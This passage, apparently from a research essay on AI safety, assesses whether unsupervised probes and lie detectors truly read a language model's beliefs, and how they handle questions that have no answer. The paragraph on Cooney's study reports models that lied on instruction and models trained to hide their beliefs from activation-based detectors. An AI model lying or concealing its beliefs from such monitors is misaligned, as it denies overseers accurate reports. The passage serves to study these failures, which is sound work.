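A probe can track any yes-or-no feature of the statement, such as whether it mentions a city, by outputting $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the feature is present and the reverse when it is absent. Both loss terms are then zero, so the probe is perfectly consistent and confident, but its output has nothing to do with belief. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features satisfy the consistency condition in this way, and reports experiments in which unsupervised methods found whatever feature was most prominent.

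In later work, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating an internal state as a representation of belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the state should usually match the facts, respect logical relations such as negation, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. They draw on evidence that criteria used alone have limitations.

A researcher can test coherence and use on hard items without labels, and can test uniformity across many kinds of easy item. Testing accuracy requires an answer key. A feature that tracks what experts would accept might meet all four criteria on easy items. It would match the facts there, experts rarely accept both a statement and its negation, and using it would help a model predict human writing. The criteria rule out many poor candidates but may not distinguish this feature from the model's own belief.

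The evidence that current probes read beliefs is mixed. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on two groups of models. In 31 models that lied because a prompt told them to, detectors worked better the more capable the model was. In 13 others, trained to hide beliefs that were visible in their written reasoning, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the written reasoning of these 13 models had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were readable there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

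Known mistakes on easy problems are also imperfect substitutes for mistakes on hard ones. A model may get a school question wrong because it learned a common misconception, and a research question wrong because it overlooked a subtle case. Recording a probe's scores on open problems, then checking the scores once someone solves those problems, would give more relevant evidence. But that evidence would arrive slowly, and people will probably solve the easier problems first.

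### When the question has no answer

Some questions are matters of value, and others are too vague to have a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims, such as that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in between. They measured this with

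$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2},$$

where $G$ and $P$ are the scores for mathematics and politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. If the averages are equal and the variances are 4 for mathematics and 1 for politics, the result is $2/2.5 = 80\%$. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 50%.

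In Llama 3.1 70B, some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but every unsupervised and easy-trained method had a relative confidence below 60%. A low value doesn't always mean overconfidence about politics, because it can also come from a gap between the average scores for the two subjects. In the example, a 4-point gap would lower the result from 80% to 31% even if the political scores varied just as widely. CCS, which had learned to tell mathematics from politics, had such a gap. More worryingly, bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, according to a shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

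A probe trained on labeled examples from both sets, with a target of 0.5 for political claims, did well, so the activations contained enough information to distinguish the two kinds of claim. The easy-trained probe could fit its training data without that information, because every number comparison is either true or false.

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining methods. For example, they trained one probe on both labeled easy items and unlabeled hard ones, and they weighted many directions by how well each did on easy items. Some combinations helped on some datasets, but no technique did reliably well on added features, unbalanced data and unanswerable questions. They didn't test fine-tuned models, so a reward model might do better or worse.

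Easy items can expose this fault if some of them have no answer. Political claims are a crude choice because they look nothing like mathematics. A school math problem with a necessary number removed would be a closer match, and people can easily recognize it as unanswerable. A probe that still scores one proposed answer as confidently correct would probably do the same with a badly posed research question. Passing this test is weaker evidence about how the probe handles a research question that has an answer the model can't find, because nothing is missing from that question's text.

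In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) offer a possible improvement by combining a probe that has more than two classes with conformal prediction. Conformal prediction uses labeled examples to determine how strong a score must be to support a particular answer. Its standard guarantee assumes that new items come from the same distribution as those examples. A threshold set on school problems therefore has no guarantee on research proofs, even if the probe reads the same feature in both.
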